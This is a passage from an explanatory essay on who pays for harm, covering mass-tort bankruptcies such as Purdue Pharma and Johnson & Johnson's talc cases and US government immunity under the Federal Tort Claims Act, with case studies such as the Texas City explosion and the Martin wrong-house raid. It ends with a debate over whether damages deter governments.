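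Many of these companies left behind a trust that pays victims, including those who fall ill later. To save money for future victims, a trust typically pays only a percentage of the value it assigns to a claim. RAND found in 2010 that the median was 25%. The Manville trust cut its rate from 10% to 5% in 2001, so a mesothelioma claim it later valued at $350,000 brought $17,500. GAO counted about $17.5 billion in trust payments on 3.3 million claims from 1988 through 2010, or roughly $5,300 per claim, although one person can claim from several trusts.

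The prospect of these payments probably could not have deterred much. A firm that discounts future costs at 7% a year treats $200 million due in forty years as about $13 million today. Time limits on lawsuits can also expire before a slow-developing disease appears, although in many states the limit starts running only when the victim discovers the illness.

In 1994 Congress created a special rule for asbestos bankruptcies. If at least 75% of the claimants who vote agree, a court can send all present and future claims to a trust and bar suits against certain related parties, such as insurers and parent companies, that never went bankrupt. Other companies facing mass claims wanted similar protection.

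### Purdue Pharma's owners

Bankruptcy halts lawsuits against a company and gathers its assets into one pool, called the estate. In a reorganization under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the court approves a plan for dividing the money, and the plan binds even creditors who voted against it. For mass claims this can be fairer than ordinary litigation, where the first few winners might take everything, but it also caps what the company pays.

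Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, when it faced thousands of lawsuits over its marketing. It has twice pleaded guilty to federal crimes. According to the Supreme Court, its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the preceding decade, but ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* reports that nearly half of the payouts from 2008 to 2018 went to taxes. The first bankruptcy plan, which a court approved in 2021, required the family to pay $4.3 billion over nine years, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). The family later raised its offer to as much as $6 billion. In return, nobody could sue the Sacklers over opioids, not even victims who had never agreed to give up that right, and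 none of the Sacklers had to file for bankruptcy.

The Supreme Court rejected the plan on June 27, 2024, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) explains the majority's reasoning. Bankruptcy frees debtors from their debts in exchange for virtually all their assets, but the Sacklers wanted that protection without handing over theirs. The plan's supporters relied on a clause that allows "any other appropriate provision," but the majority read it as covering only provisions like those listed before it, which all concern the bankrupt company itself. Congress had also written a special rule allowing such releases only in asbestos cases. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that victims might recover nothing without the release. Purdue had promised to pay what the Sacklers were held to owe, so suits against the family could have emptied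 the company's bankruptcy estate.

The family ended up offering more. In November 2025, a judge approved a new plan that requires the Sacklers to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years and lets those who don't accept the settlement still sue them (Mulvihill, 2025, *Judge formally approves opioid settlement for Purdue Pharma and Sackler family members*). The $7.4 billion settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. Purdue dissolved, a new company called Knoa Pharma took over its factories, and more than 30 million internal documents are to become public. The litigation isn't quite finished, as Purdue's bankruptcy trust in October accused one Sackler couple of still trying to block parts of the plan (Zigterman, 2026, *Purdue Trusts Say Sackler Bid Again Destabilizes Ch. 11 Plan*).

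Despite the size of the total, many individual victims will get little or nothing. About $865 million is for individuals, and most of the rest goes to governments. Nearly 140,000 people filed claims, but by April 2026 the judge had rejected more than 40% of them, according to The Straits Times' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated*. The earlier plan offered $3,500 to people who swore that they had taken a Purdue drug but had no records. The new plan requires records, but the trustee didn't request them until May 2025, when many doctors and pharmacies had already destroyed theirs. ProPublica and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* found that fewer than half of claimants would receive anything. Those who qualify could get around $8,000 or $16,000.

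The Supreme Court preserved victims' right to sue, but few can benefit from it. No individual has ever won a suit against Purdue or the Sacklers over a personal addiction.

### Johnson & Johnson's three bankruptcies

Johnson & Johnson tried to use bankruptcy even though it was not short of money. Tens of thousands of people said its talc powders had given them cancer, which it denies, and one Missouri verdict cost it more than $2 billion in 2021. That year it used a Texas law that lets a company split itself in two. It put the talc claims in a new subsidiary, LTL Management, and had LTL file for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this maneuver the "Texas two-step."

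It failed three times:

- A federal appeals court ordered the first case dismissed in January 2023. J&J had promised to fund LTL, which could draw on about $61.5 billion, so the subsidiary was not in financial distress.
- LTL filed again in April 2023 and offered $8.9 billion, a sum that Nachawati Law Group's *Victims, Johnson & Johnson Reach Multibillion-Dollar Resolution of Talc-Cancer Lawsuits* (2023) welcomed on behalf of its clients. A judge dismissed that case in July for the same basic reason.
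- Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in September 2024 with a plan worth about $8 billion over 25 years. J&J reported support from 83% of claimants, comfortably above 75%, but on March 31, 2025 a Texas judge refused to approve the plan, citing irregularities in the vote and releases that went too far.

J&J then went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts. Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced that it would reverse about $7 billion in reserves, and said it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in 11 years. On July 22, 2026, a federal magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs in about 69,000 cases until November 19 to show why the court should not dismiss their cases. The judge issued the order because the plaintiffs' experts couldn't rule out other causes of each woman's cancer.

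Five days later J&J announced a $5.5 billion settlement covering about 76,000 claims, an average of roughly $72,000 before legal fees. It takes effect only if the plaintiffs in at least 95% of the claims join, and the first payment would come in 2027, according to Johnson & Johnson (2026). One of the plaintiffs' negotiators says the total could reach $7 billion, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *J&J proposes US$5.5bn settlement for ovarian talc claims* (2026). Unlike the bankruptcy plans, the deal doesn't cover women who sue later. Claims over mesothelioma also continue, and a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million in November, according to Salvatore's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* (2026).

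The courts stopped Johnson & Johnson, a solvent company, from using bankruptcy to settle with everyone at once, but it is unclear whether this left the claimants better off. The settlement offer fell, though it now covers fewer people and the evidence against the company looks weaker.

A company can sometimes limit future claims without filing for bankruptcy. In November 2026, a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion over claims that Bayer's weed killer Roundup causes lymphoma, which Bayer denies. The settlement includes users who fall ill in later years. According to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, the plaintiffs had little bargaining power by then because the Supreme Court had ruled in June that federal labeling rules bar state-law claims that Bayer should have warned of cancer.

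### Unknown causes, small losses and arbitration

The deciding issue in the talc order was specific causation, the question of what made a particular person ill. If a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130, it caused 30 of them, but each patient can show only a 23% chance (30 out of 130) that the chemical caused theirs. A court that requires each patient to show that the chemical was more likely than not the cause would reject every claim. If the number had risen to 250, each patient could show a 60% chance (150 out of 250), and the firm might have to pay for all 250 cancers, including the 100 that the chemical didn't cause.

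Victims may also know which substance hurt them but not who made it. Many Purdue claimants fail for this reason, because medical records tend to list the drug and not the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, without identifying the firm that sold it. Each defendant would pay according to its share of the market. This deters harm well, since over many cases each firm pays for roughly the harm it did. But most courts have confined the rule to DES and a few similar products.

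When a firm takes $20 from each of ten million customers, it does $200 million of harm, but no one will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action solves this by joining the claims in one suit. To prevent this, many companies use contracts that send disputes to private arbitration and forbid customers to combine their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began with a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a supposedly free phone, the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such terms even where a state considers them unfair. Few people bring small claims alone under these contracts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied arbitration over several kinds of financial product and found about 25 consumer claims a year for $1,000 or less. The Bureau's 2017 rule against these terms never took effect, because Congress repealed it.

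Lawyers have since partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each, and Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after about 75,000 customers filed. Arbitration also binds only people who agreed to it, which the neighbors of a chemical plant normally haven't done.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A firm can save money by not investigating its own dangers, because an investigation creates evidence that victims can use in court. Suppose a company that can pay any damages in full suspects a flaw in its plant. The expected harm from accidents is $6 million a year, and victims could prove their case 40% of the time, so the company expects to pay $2.4 million a year. An internal study would lead it to install a cooling system that costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm to $2 million. But the study's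 findings would also let victims prove their case 80% of the time, so the company would still expect to pay $1.6 million in damages, for a total of $3.6 million a year. The company therefore saves $1.2 million a year by skipping the study, even though the study would lead it to prevent $4 million of expected harm.

In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated in a memo that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company $2.40 per car. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 per death and divided by 41 million cars. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw the memo in a suit by six people who were burned when another car hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The jury awarded them $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages. GM said that the memo had played no part in its design decisions. The judge cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion, and GM later settled.

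Jurors may have been punishing GM for leaving the fuel tank where it was rather than for its cost calculations. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this on mock jurors and found that they gave companies little credit for having analyzed a risk. They also tended to award higher damages when a company had placed a higher value on a human life, the opposite of what deterrence requires.

Ignorance isn't a safe defense, however. In Borel's case the court said manufacturers had to know what an expert would know and had a duty to test their products. Under strict liability a firm may have to pay even if it didn't know of the danger. Firms are therefore most tempted not to look where outsiders are unlikely to discover the danger on their own.

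Lawmakers and judges have sometimes kept a company's own safety work from being used against it in court. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but many courts still admit the investigation that led to the repair. In 1970 a federal court in Washington, D.C., protected a hospital's reviews of its own care, and companies elsewhere asked for a similar "self-critical analysis" privilege, mostly without success. One appeals court refused it to a cruise line in 1992, reasoning that firms already have good reason to review their safety because they want to avoid being sued. Congress protected certain patient safety reports in 2005. Many companies have their lawyers run the investigation so that attorney-client privilege covers much of it.

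Every privilege of this kind denies victims evidence they may have no other way to get. The Environmental Protection Agency has opposed state laws that keep companies' environmental audits secret. Since 1995 it has instead reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them.

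## When can a government be sued?

Nobody can sue the US government except in the ways that Congress has allowed. A victim with excellent proof of the government's carelessness can therefore still lose, even though the government can always find the money to pay. A company that escapes paying for harm, by contrast, has usually run out of money or left its victims without proof.

### How an English rule outlived the king

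In medieval England nobody could sue the king in the royal courts, just as nobody could sue a lord in the lord's own court. A subject with a grievance could submit a petition of right, and a court would hear it if the king consented. The procedure helped people recover land, goods and later debts, but it didn't cover torts. When the Houses of Parliament burned in 1834, the fire destroyed furniture belonging to the Speaker of the House of Commons, who blamed careless servants of the Crown. A court ruled in 1843 that the Crown was not liable for their negligence. The Speaker could have sued the servants themselves, but he could have recovered only as much as they owned.

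The United States kept sovereign immunity after it got rid of the king, although the Constitution doesn't state the rule. In 1793 the Supreme Court let a creditor from South Carolina sue Georgia, and the states quickly ratified the Eleventh Amendment to keep such suits out of federal court. For the federal government, judges mostly took immunity for granted. Justice Samuel Miller remarked in 1882 that the Supreme Court had never explained the reasons for it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a reason in 1907, when he wrote that nobody can have a legal right against the authority that makes the law on which the right depends. This may explain why a legislature can refuse suits, but it doesn't justify refusing them.

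Until 1946, a person hurt by a careless federal driver had to ask Congress for a private bill, a law to compensate that one person. Members of the 1941–42 Congress introduced 1,829 private claim bills and approved 593, which paid about $1 million in total, or roughly $1,700 each, according to figures the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The bills took up a great deal of Congress's time, and Contino and Kuersten note that some of the public came to see the system as unjust.

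### What the 1946 act permits

The Federal Tort Claims Act replaced most of these bills with a right to sue. It makes the United States liable for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees at work, wherever a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act happened. If the Toledo tank had belonged to a federal agency, a court would use Ohio law to decide what counted as carelessness. But the neighbors could not rely on strict liability, because the Supreme Court has interpreted the statute to require a negligent or wrongful act, no matter how dangerous the activity is.

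A neighbor would first have to file a claim with the agency within two years and ask for a specific sum, and that sum normally limits what a court can award later. The agency then has six months to pay, settle or refuse. If it refuses in writing, the neighbor has six months to sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The neighbor's lawyer can take at most 25% of the award, or 20% if the agency settles before a suit. Contino and Kuersten report that people filed 3,030 tort suits against the United States in the 2022 fiscal year and that the government paid about $525 million under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

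The act has thirteen exceptions, which bar claims over lost mail, tax collection, quarantines, wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries, among other things. Another bars claims over many deliberate wrongs, such as libel and deceit. The act also doesn't cover the work of independent contractors, who have some defenses of their own.

These exceptions have mattered more since 1988, when Congress shielded federal employees from tort suits over their work. Sisk (2025) points out in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* that the employee keeps this protection even when an exception also protects the government, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

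### When does a choice count as policy?

The discretionary function exception does the most to narrow the Federal Tort Claims Act. It bars any claim based on an official's use of discretion, or failure to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused." Congress wanted to stop people from using damages suits to challenge public policy. But almost everything an employee does involves some choice, so the act's value depends on which choices courts treat as discretionary.

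The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for the discretionary function exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a suit by the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. A court first asks whether the employee had a choice, which they did not if a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If the employee had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind Congress meant to protect, meaning one based on social, economic or political policy. The exception applies only if the answer to both questions is yes. The Berkovitz family said that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required, so their suit could go ahead.

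Suppose federal rules require an inspector to check the Toledo tank every month, and the inspector skips October. The exception doesn't apply, because the rules left the inspector no choice. The case ends at the first step of the test, and the neighbors can try to prove negligence. Now suppose the rules leave the timing to the agency, which has few inspectors and decides to visit each tank every three years. The exception applies even if three years was foolishly long, because the agency was choosing how to spread a limited budget across many risks.

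In 1984, the Supreme Court decided a case much like the second example. A fire on a Varig airliner had killed more than 120 people near Paris, and the victims' families said the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the plane without properly checking a lavatory trash bin. Advocate Magazine's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception* explains that the agency spot-checked manufacturers' work because it had only 400 engineers to review thousands of drawings. The Court held that the exception protected both the spot-check policy and the engineers who carried it out.

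A harder case is an inspector who visits on time but misreads the gauge. No rule specifies how to read a gauge, but misreading one hardly seems like a policy decision. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a case about federal officials who had helped run a failing savings bank, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception can cover day-to-day decisions as well as high-level plans, provided they are "susceptible to policy analysis." The Court gave careless driving on official business as an example of a choice that isn't, and misreading a gauge seems much like that.

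However, many lower courts have since used that phrase to ask whether an official could have had a policy reason, even if the official had none. Sisk describes a 370-pound mountain goat that menaced hikers in Olympic National Park for years. A park manager warned in writing that it might soon hurt someone, and in 2010 it gored a hiker named Robert Boardman, who bled to death. When Boardman's widow sued, park officials declared that visitors enjoyed seeing the goat. The government won, even though the park had no policy of keeping goats for that reason. Its manual treated mountain goats as an invasive species that staff could eradicate, especially if they endangered the public.

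Sisk's best argument is that courts now treat the ordinary considerations in a negligence case as policy judgments. If weighing cost against safety, as everyone must under the Hand formula, makes a decision a matter of policy, then almost any careless decision qualifies. One appeals court protected the design of a walkway outside a federal building because it involved safety, cost and aesthetics, which private landlords also weigh when they decide whether to repair a staircase.

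The government usually wins these disputes. The legal researcher Stephen Nelson studied district judges' rulings from 1946 through 2007 on motions to end such cases before trial. The government won 69.9% of them before *Gaubert* and 76.3% afterward. Sisk counted appeals from 2014 through 2023 in which the courts asked whether a decision was susceptible to policy analysis. The government won on that question in 69 of 78 appeals, or 88.5%. In six more appeals, the courts found that a mandatory rule left no discretion for at least one claim. If those count as losses, the government's share falls to 82%.

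The two sets of figures show that a victim who has to argue about this exception will probably lose. They don't show that the government's success rate rose from 76% to 88%, because they cover different courts and different rulings. They also leave out claims that agencies paid without contesting them.

### Texas City

The first big test of the exception came from one of the worst industrial accidents in American history. After the Second World War, the United States had to feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Shipping enough food was impractical, so the government decided to ship fertilizer and reopened idle ammunition plants to make it. The fertilizer was ammonium nitrate, which had long been used in explosives. The Army planned to coat it with wax, rosin and petroleum jelly to keep it dry, and to pack it in paper bags labeled "Fertilizer," with no warning. Some plants bagged it while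 it was still at around 200°F.

The government had received warnings. A wartime agency had stopped tests of the product's fire and explosion risks partway through, against the laboratory's advice. In January 1947 the railroads' safety bureau wrote to the Army about a boxcar fire and suggested bagging the fertilizer at a lower temperature. The officers in charge of two plants advised against this because cooling would have raised costs or cut production.

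On April 16, 1947, at about 8:15 a.m., workers in Texas City saw smoke in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French government ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertilizer. The captain had the hatches closed and steam pumped in, which was normal practice but didn't work because ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen. The ship blew up within about an hour. The fire spread to the *High Flyer*, which carried more fertilizer and 2,000 tons of sulfur, and that ship exploded early the next morning. More than 560 people died and some 3,000 were injured.

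The victims brought about 300 claims against the United States for a total of $200 million, and agreed to let one claim decide liability for all. The trial judge found the government negligent in almost everything it had done with the fertilizer, and awarded $75,000 for the death of Henry Dalehite.

In *Dalehite*, the Supreme Court threw out the award by four votes to three. Justice Stanley Reed accepted the findings of carelessness for the sake of argument and held that they made no difference. In Reed's view, discretion covered both the cabinet's decision to export fertilizer and the specifications for the coating, the bags, the labels and the temperature, because officials had set these specifications in a plan after weighing cost, output and safety. Workers who followed the plan could not make the government liable either.

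Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, agreed that nobody should be able to sue over the decision to send aid, but he found no sign that anyone at that level had knowingly accepted the risk of an explosion. He reasoned that the government was making and shipping fertilizer just as private manufacturers do, and that a private manufacturer that put production ahead of safety so consistently would have had to pay damages. Jackson wrote that the old doctrine now read "The King can do only little wrongs" if the act covered little more than traffic accidents.

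Sisk thinks courts now apply the exception far too broadly but still defends the result. The Army did consider lower temperatures, and it rejected them while whole countries were short of food. That fairly distinguishes Texas City from the goat, but it doesn't fully answer Jackson. The officers weighed damaged bags and fires against lost production, and nobody seems to have asked what would happen if a shipload exploded in a town.

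The victims had to ask Congress for money, as they would have before 1946. HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) describes a Senate subcommittee's 1955 hearings on a bill to settle their claims. Congress passed a relief law that year, and by 1957 the government had paid nearly $17 million on 1,394 claims.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the government exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over ranches and small towns. Thousands of sheep died after tests in 1953. Their owners sued and lost in 1956, because the judge accepted the government's evidence that radiation had not killed the sheep. In 1982 the same judge found that government witnesses and lawyers had deceived the court, and he ordered a new trial, but an appeals court reversed that order.

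Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and other illnesses. After a trial of 24 sample cases, Judge Bruce Jenkins ruled for ten of the plaintiffs in 1984. He found that the government had been negligent because it monitored the fallout poorly and failed to tell people about simple precautions, such as staying indoors or washing off the dust. He did not object to the decision to test bombs.

The appeals court threw out the awards in 1987. It held that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had discretion over what to tell the public, and that the exception applied even if the commission had been careless. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1990 Congress created a fund for some of the victims.

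Texas City and the Nevada tests were among the most harmful things the government did to its own citizens in those years, and in both cases the size of the program helped the government's defense. Senior officials plan large, dangerous projects in detail, and those plans look like policy, whereas no such plan exists when a mail truck runs a red light.

### Soldiers

Soldiers have even fewer rights to sue than civilians. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled on three cases together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, another had died after treatment by Army surgeons, and a third had lived for months with an Army towel in his abdomen after an operation. The Court held that service members cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries that are "incident to service."

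This rule isn't in the act, whose exception for the military covers only combat in wartime. The Court reasoned that no private person commands an army, that soldiers' rights should not depend on which state they are posted to, and that soldiers already receive benefits for injury and death. Later decisions added that lawsuits would undermine discipline. That concern is serious when a soldier wants to challenge an officer's orders, but it has little to do with a surgeon leaving a towel inside a patient.

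*Feres* also blocked suits by soldiers whom the Army had ordered to stand near nuclear tests. In 1987, the Court used the same reasoning to reject a suit by James Stanley, a sergeant who had secretly been given LSD in a 1958 Army experiment. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that year that *Feres* was wrong, and Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged the Court to reconsider it. Congress has softened the rule only slightly. Since 2019, service members harmed by military doctors have been able to file a claim with the Defense Department, but they still cannot take it to court.

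### Suing officials, cities and states

The simplest way around immunity is to seek a court order instead of money. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court let railroad shareholders obtain an injunction against Minnesota's attorney general, who was about to enforce a rate law they considered unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law acts without the state's authority, so the suit isn't against the state. This is a convenient fiction, since the order still stops the state from enforcing its law. In 1976 Congress consented to most suits that seek orders against federal agencies. But an injunction only governs future conduct, so it doesn't compensate people who have already been harmed.

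Section 1983, a law Congress passed in 1871 to fight the Ku Klux Klan, lets people sue state and local officials personally for damages when those officials violate their federal rights. Ordinary carelessness usually isn't enough to make an official liable. Victims can also sue a city, but since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they have had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, because a city isn't liable under this law merely for employing the official responsible.

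States are better protected than cities. The Supreme Court has extended their immunity well beyond the words of the Eleventh Amendment, to suits by a state's own citizens and even to suits in its own courts. Congress can override that immunity in some cases, mainly to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of equal protection and due process, but it didn't do so in section 1983. Most states have passed their own tort claims laws, many of which cap damages.

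Officials sued under section 1983 have a further defense, qualified immunity, which the Supreme Court introduced in 1967 for officers who had acted reasonably and in good faith. Since *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), good faith has no longer mattered. An official owes damages only for violating a right that was "clearly established" at the time, and to prove this a victim generally needs an earlier case with very similar facts. *Through the Federal Accountability Looking Glass* (Jaicomo and Bidwell, 2025), written by two lawyers who sue officials for a living, gives examples. Prison staff who censored a prisoner's emails escaped liability because earlier cases had concerned paper mail. Officers who let a dog bite a suspect who had surrendered also escaped liability, because the suspect in the earlier case had held his body differently.

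A court can also grant qualified immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law. The case then doesn't establish the right at issue, so the next official who does the same thing can raise the same defense.

Section 1983 doesn't cover federal officials. But in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages directly under the Constitution after they searched his home without a warrant. The Court had approved two other kinds of *Bivens* claim by 1980 and has refused to add any since. After *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), even a small difference from those three cases can defeat a claim.

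### The wrong house in Atlanta

Before dawn on October 18, 2017, an FBI team looking for a gang member broke down the door of Curtrina Martin's house in Atlanta and set off a stun grenade. Agents handcuffed her partner, Toi Cliatt, and pointed guns at the couple while her seven-year-old son lay terrified in another room. The suspect lived a few houses away, on another street. Lawrence Guerra, the agent in charge, blamed the mistake on a personal GPS device, which he later threw away.

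In 1973, federal narcotics agents raided the homes of two innocent families in Collinsville, Illinois. The families could not sue the government because the Federal Tort Claims Act then barred claims over most deliberate wrongs. Congress tried to provide for such cases the following year by amending the act to allow suits for assault, false arrest and four other wrongs by federal law enforcement officers.

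The Martin family still lost in the lower courts. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously revived their suit in *Martin v. United States*. Rejecting the view of the appeals court in Atlanta, it held that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, does not protect the government from claims under the act. But it also held that the 1974 amendment overrides only the exception for deliberate wrongs, so the family still had to get past the discretionary function exception. *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls the decision "vanishingly narrow" because the justices declined to say how far that exception reaches.

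At the next hearing, in March 2026, the government's lawyer said that the FBI had no policy telling agents how to find the right address. The lead agent had relied on GPS and his memory of the suspect's house. Judge Adalberto Jordan replied, "That doesn't seem policy-based to me," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘It’s very hard.’ FBI raid on Atlanta family stumps federal judge* (2026). Jordan also complained that his court's more than 60 decisions on the exception were "all over the place."

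The court ruled for the government on that question anyway later that year, because it had to follow its own precedents. It is one of only two federal appeals courts to hold squarely that the exception can protect unconstitutional conduct. By contrast, the appeals court in Boston upheld an award of more than $100 million over men whom the FBI had helped imprison for a murder they didn't commit. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules* reports that all three judges in the Martin case urged their full court to reconsider its precedents, and the Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief* asks it to do so.

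The same ruling took away Guerra's qualified immunity. According to CBS News' *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid*, the judges said a jury could find that he had failed to make reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. The family's claim against him can now proceed, about nine years after the raid. Unlike most claims against federal agents, it closely resembles the one the Supreme Court allowed in *Bivens*.

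In February 2026, the Supreme Court read another part of the act in the government's favor. Lebene Konan, a landlord in Euless, Texas, alleged that she lost tenants because postal workers deliberately withheld mail from her and her tenants. The act bars claims over the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail. In *United States Postal Service et al. v. Konan* (2026), five justices held that mail can be lost or miscarry because someone refuses to deliver it. They relied on dictionaries and newspapers from before 1946, some of which described stolen letters as having miscarried. Four justices disagreed, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the exception doesn't cover a malicious decision to withhold mail, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Americans can't sue USPS, even if mail is intentionally not delivered*.

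### Britain, France and Germany

Britain, where sovereign immunity began, gave up most of it a year after the United States passed its act. Government departments had long avoided injustice by naming an employee for the victim to sue and then paying the damages. This arrangement broke down in 1946, when the judges in a case about two boys who had walked into a minefield objected to treating an officer as responsible when he might have had nothing to do with the accident. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made the Crown liable for its servants' torts as if it were a private person.

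The British act has no discretionary function exception, but judges often reach a similar result by finding that an authority owed the victim no duty of care. The act barred most suits by members of the armed forces until 1987, when Parliament lifted the bar for later injuries. In 2012, the UK Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that most of the lead claims by veterans of Britain's nuclear tests had missed the time limit for lawsuits.

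French law developed differently. A wagon from a state tobacco factory in Bordeaux ran over a five-year-old girl, Agnès Blanco, and her father sued. In 1873 a special tribunal held that the state could be liable under its own rules, which administrative courts would apply. Those courts later went further than American ones. After a store of grenades exploded near Paris in 1916, killing about 30 people, France's highest administrative court made the state pay without proof of fault, because the state had exposed the neighbors to an abnormal risk. The people of Texas City would have had a strong case under that principle.

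Germany's civil code makes officials liable for breaching duties they owe to a particular person, and Article 34 of the constitution moves that liability to the state. The state can recover the money from an official only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. The victim must usually prove fault, and cannot recover for mere negligence if someone else can be made to pay.

None of these countries pays for every harm its government does, and each protects some political decisions. But all of them have accepted broad liability for decades, and their governments have continued to function. Countries can therefore choose how much immunity to keep.

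### Are the reasons for immunity good ones?

The most serious defense of immunity is the separation of powers. Elected officials have to decide whether to spend money on safer dams or on more hospitals, and a judge who hears from one injured person is badly placed to overrule them. This is a good reason to protect policy decisions, but not decisions that nobody made on policy grounds, such as leaving a dangerous goat alone. Courts already block unlawful government policies by injunction, which interferes with policy more directly than ordering the government to pay for past harm.

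A second defense is that immunity protects public money. The majority in *Konan* noted that the Postal Service handles more than 112 billion pieces of mail a year and receives about 335,000 complaints, so even small claims could add up. But when the government refuses to pay, the victim bears the whole loss, whereas taxpayers would each bear a tiny part. The $525 million that the government paid under the act in 2022 was less than 0.01 percent of federal spending. That figure would be higher without the exceptions, and one disaster could cost billions. This is a reasonable argument for capping payments, but it doesn't seem to justify leaving some victims with nothing.

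The third worry is that officials who fear lawsuits will become timid. Contino and Kuersten mention the risk that officials will base decisions on the government's exposure to damages rather than on what is best for the public. Jackson thought a little more caution might have been "wholesome" in people choosing how to bag explosive fertilizer. The worry is more convincing when officials might have to pay damages themselves, but letting victims sue the government instead, as Germany does, removes most of that fear and still compensates the victim. The latest ruling in the Martin case does nearly the reverse, protecting the government and leaving the agent to face a jury.

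## Would governments behave better if they had to pay?

Letting victims sue the government would compensate more of them, but it is harder to say whether it would also make officials more careful. The economic theory of deterrence is about firms, whose owners lose money when the firm pays damages. When a government pays, taxpayers supply the money, and the official who caused the harm often loses nothing.

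The US Supreme Court has repeatedly assumed that damages deter governments much as they deter companies. The law professor Daryl Levinson attacked this assumption in *Making Government Pay* (2000). In *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), Lawrence Rosenthal wrote that Levinson had persuaded most academics, but argued that Levinson was wrong.

### Votes instead of dollars

Levinson wrote about damages for violating constitutional rights and compensation for taking private property, but Rosenthal points out that the reasoning applies just as well to ordinary negligence. It goes like this:

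- A firm wants profits, so it takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.
- Elected officials want votes. They can't keep the money a government saves by being careful, and they don't lose the money it pays to victims.
- A payment therefore changes what a government does only if it costs the officials in charge some political support.
- Nobody can count on that happening. A payment can cost officials votes, make no difference or even help them, depending on who gains from the harmful policy and who pays the taxes.

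In Levinson's example, ten people vote on a regulation that would give six of them $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each. The regulation would do $16,000 of harm for $12,000 of benefit, so the group would be better off without it. If the law requires full compensation for the losers and all ten share the $16,000 bill equally, each of the six pays $1,600 in tax, is still $400 ahead and votes in favor.

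The duty to pay still has some effect in this example, because without it the six would vote for the regulation however badly it hurt the other four. When they have to help pay compensation, the six bear 60% of the harm, so they would reject a regulation that gained them less than $1,600 each. The ten voters behave much like a firm that expects to pay for only part of the damage it does. They would block the worst regulations but still pass those whose benefits come to between 60% and 100% of the harm.

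The example also assumes that voters know what they are paying for. In a city of a million people, a $16 million settlement costs each resident $16, and few will connect it with any particular decision.

Some harmful policies are also popular. Levinson imagines police who randomly search young men in high-crime neighborhoods. The city might owe large damages, but if the searches please enough other voters, the mayor may consider them worth the money. Compensation could even make such a policy easier to keep, because people who have received a check have less reason to campaign against it.

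Levinson's claim about firms is fairly safe, although the studies of hospitals and products suggest that liability doesn't always make firms safer. The claim about officials fits mayors better than it fits most government employees, who never face an election. A police chief may want a bigger budget, a quiet year and eventually a better job. If a settlement came out of the police budget, the chief might mind it even if no voter heard about it. A payment can therefore matter even if nobody loses votes over it, as long as it affects a budget or career that somebody cares about.

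### Money that politicians would rather spend

Rosenthal was a senior lawyer for the city of Chicago when Levinson's article appeared, and agreed with half of it. Other city lawyers sometimes argued in briefs that too much liability might lead cities to give up policing or firefighting. Rosenthal always cut this argument because no politician would ever propose that. But if damages made no political difference, it was hard to see why Chicago paid for risk managers and a legal department that fought claims vigorously.

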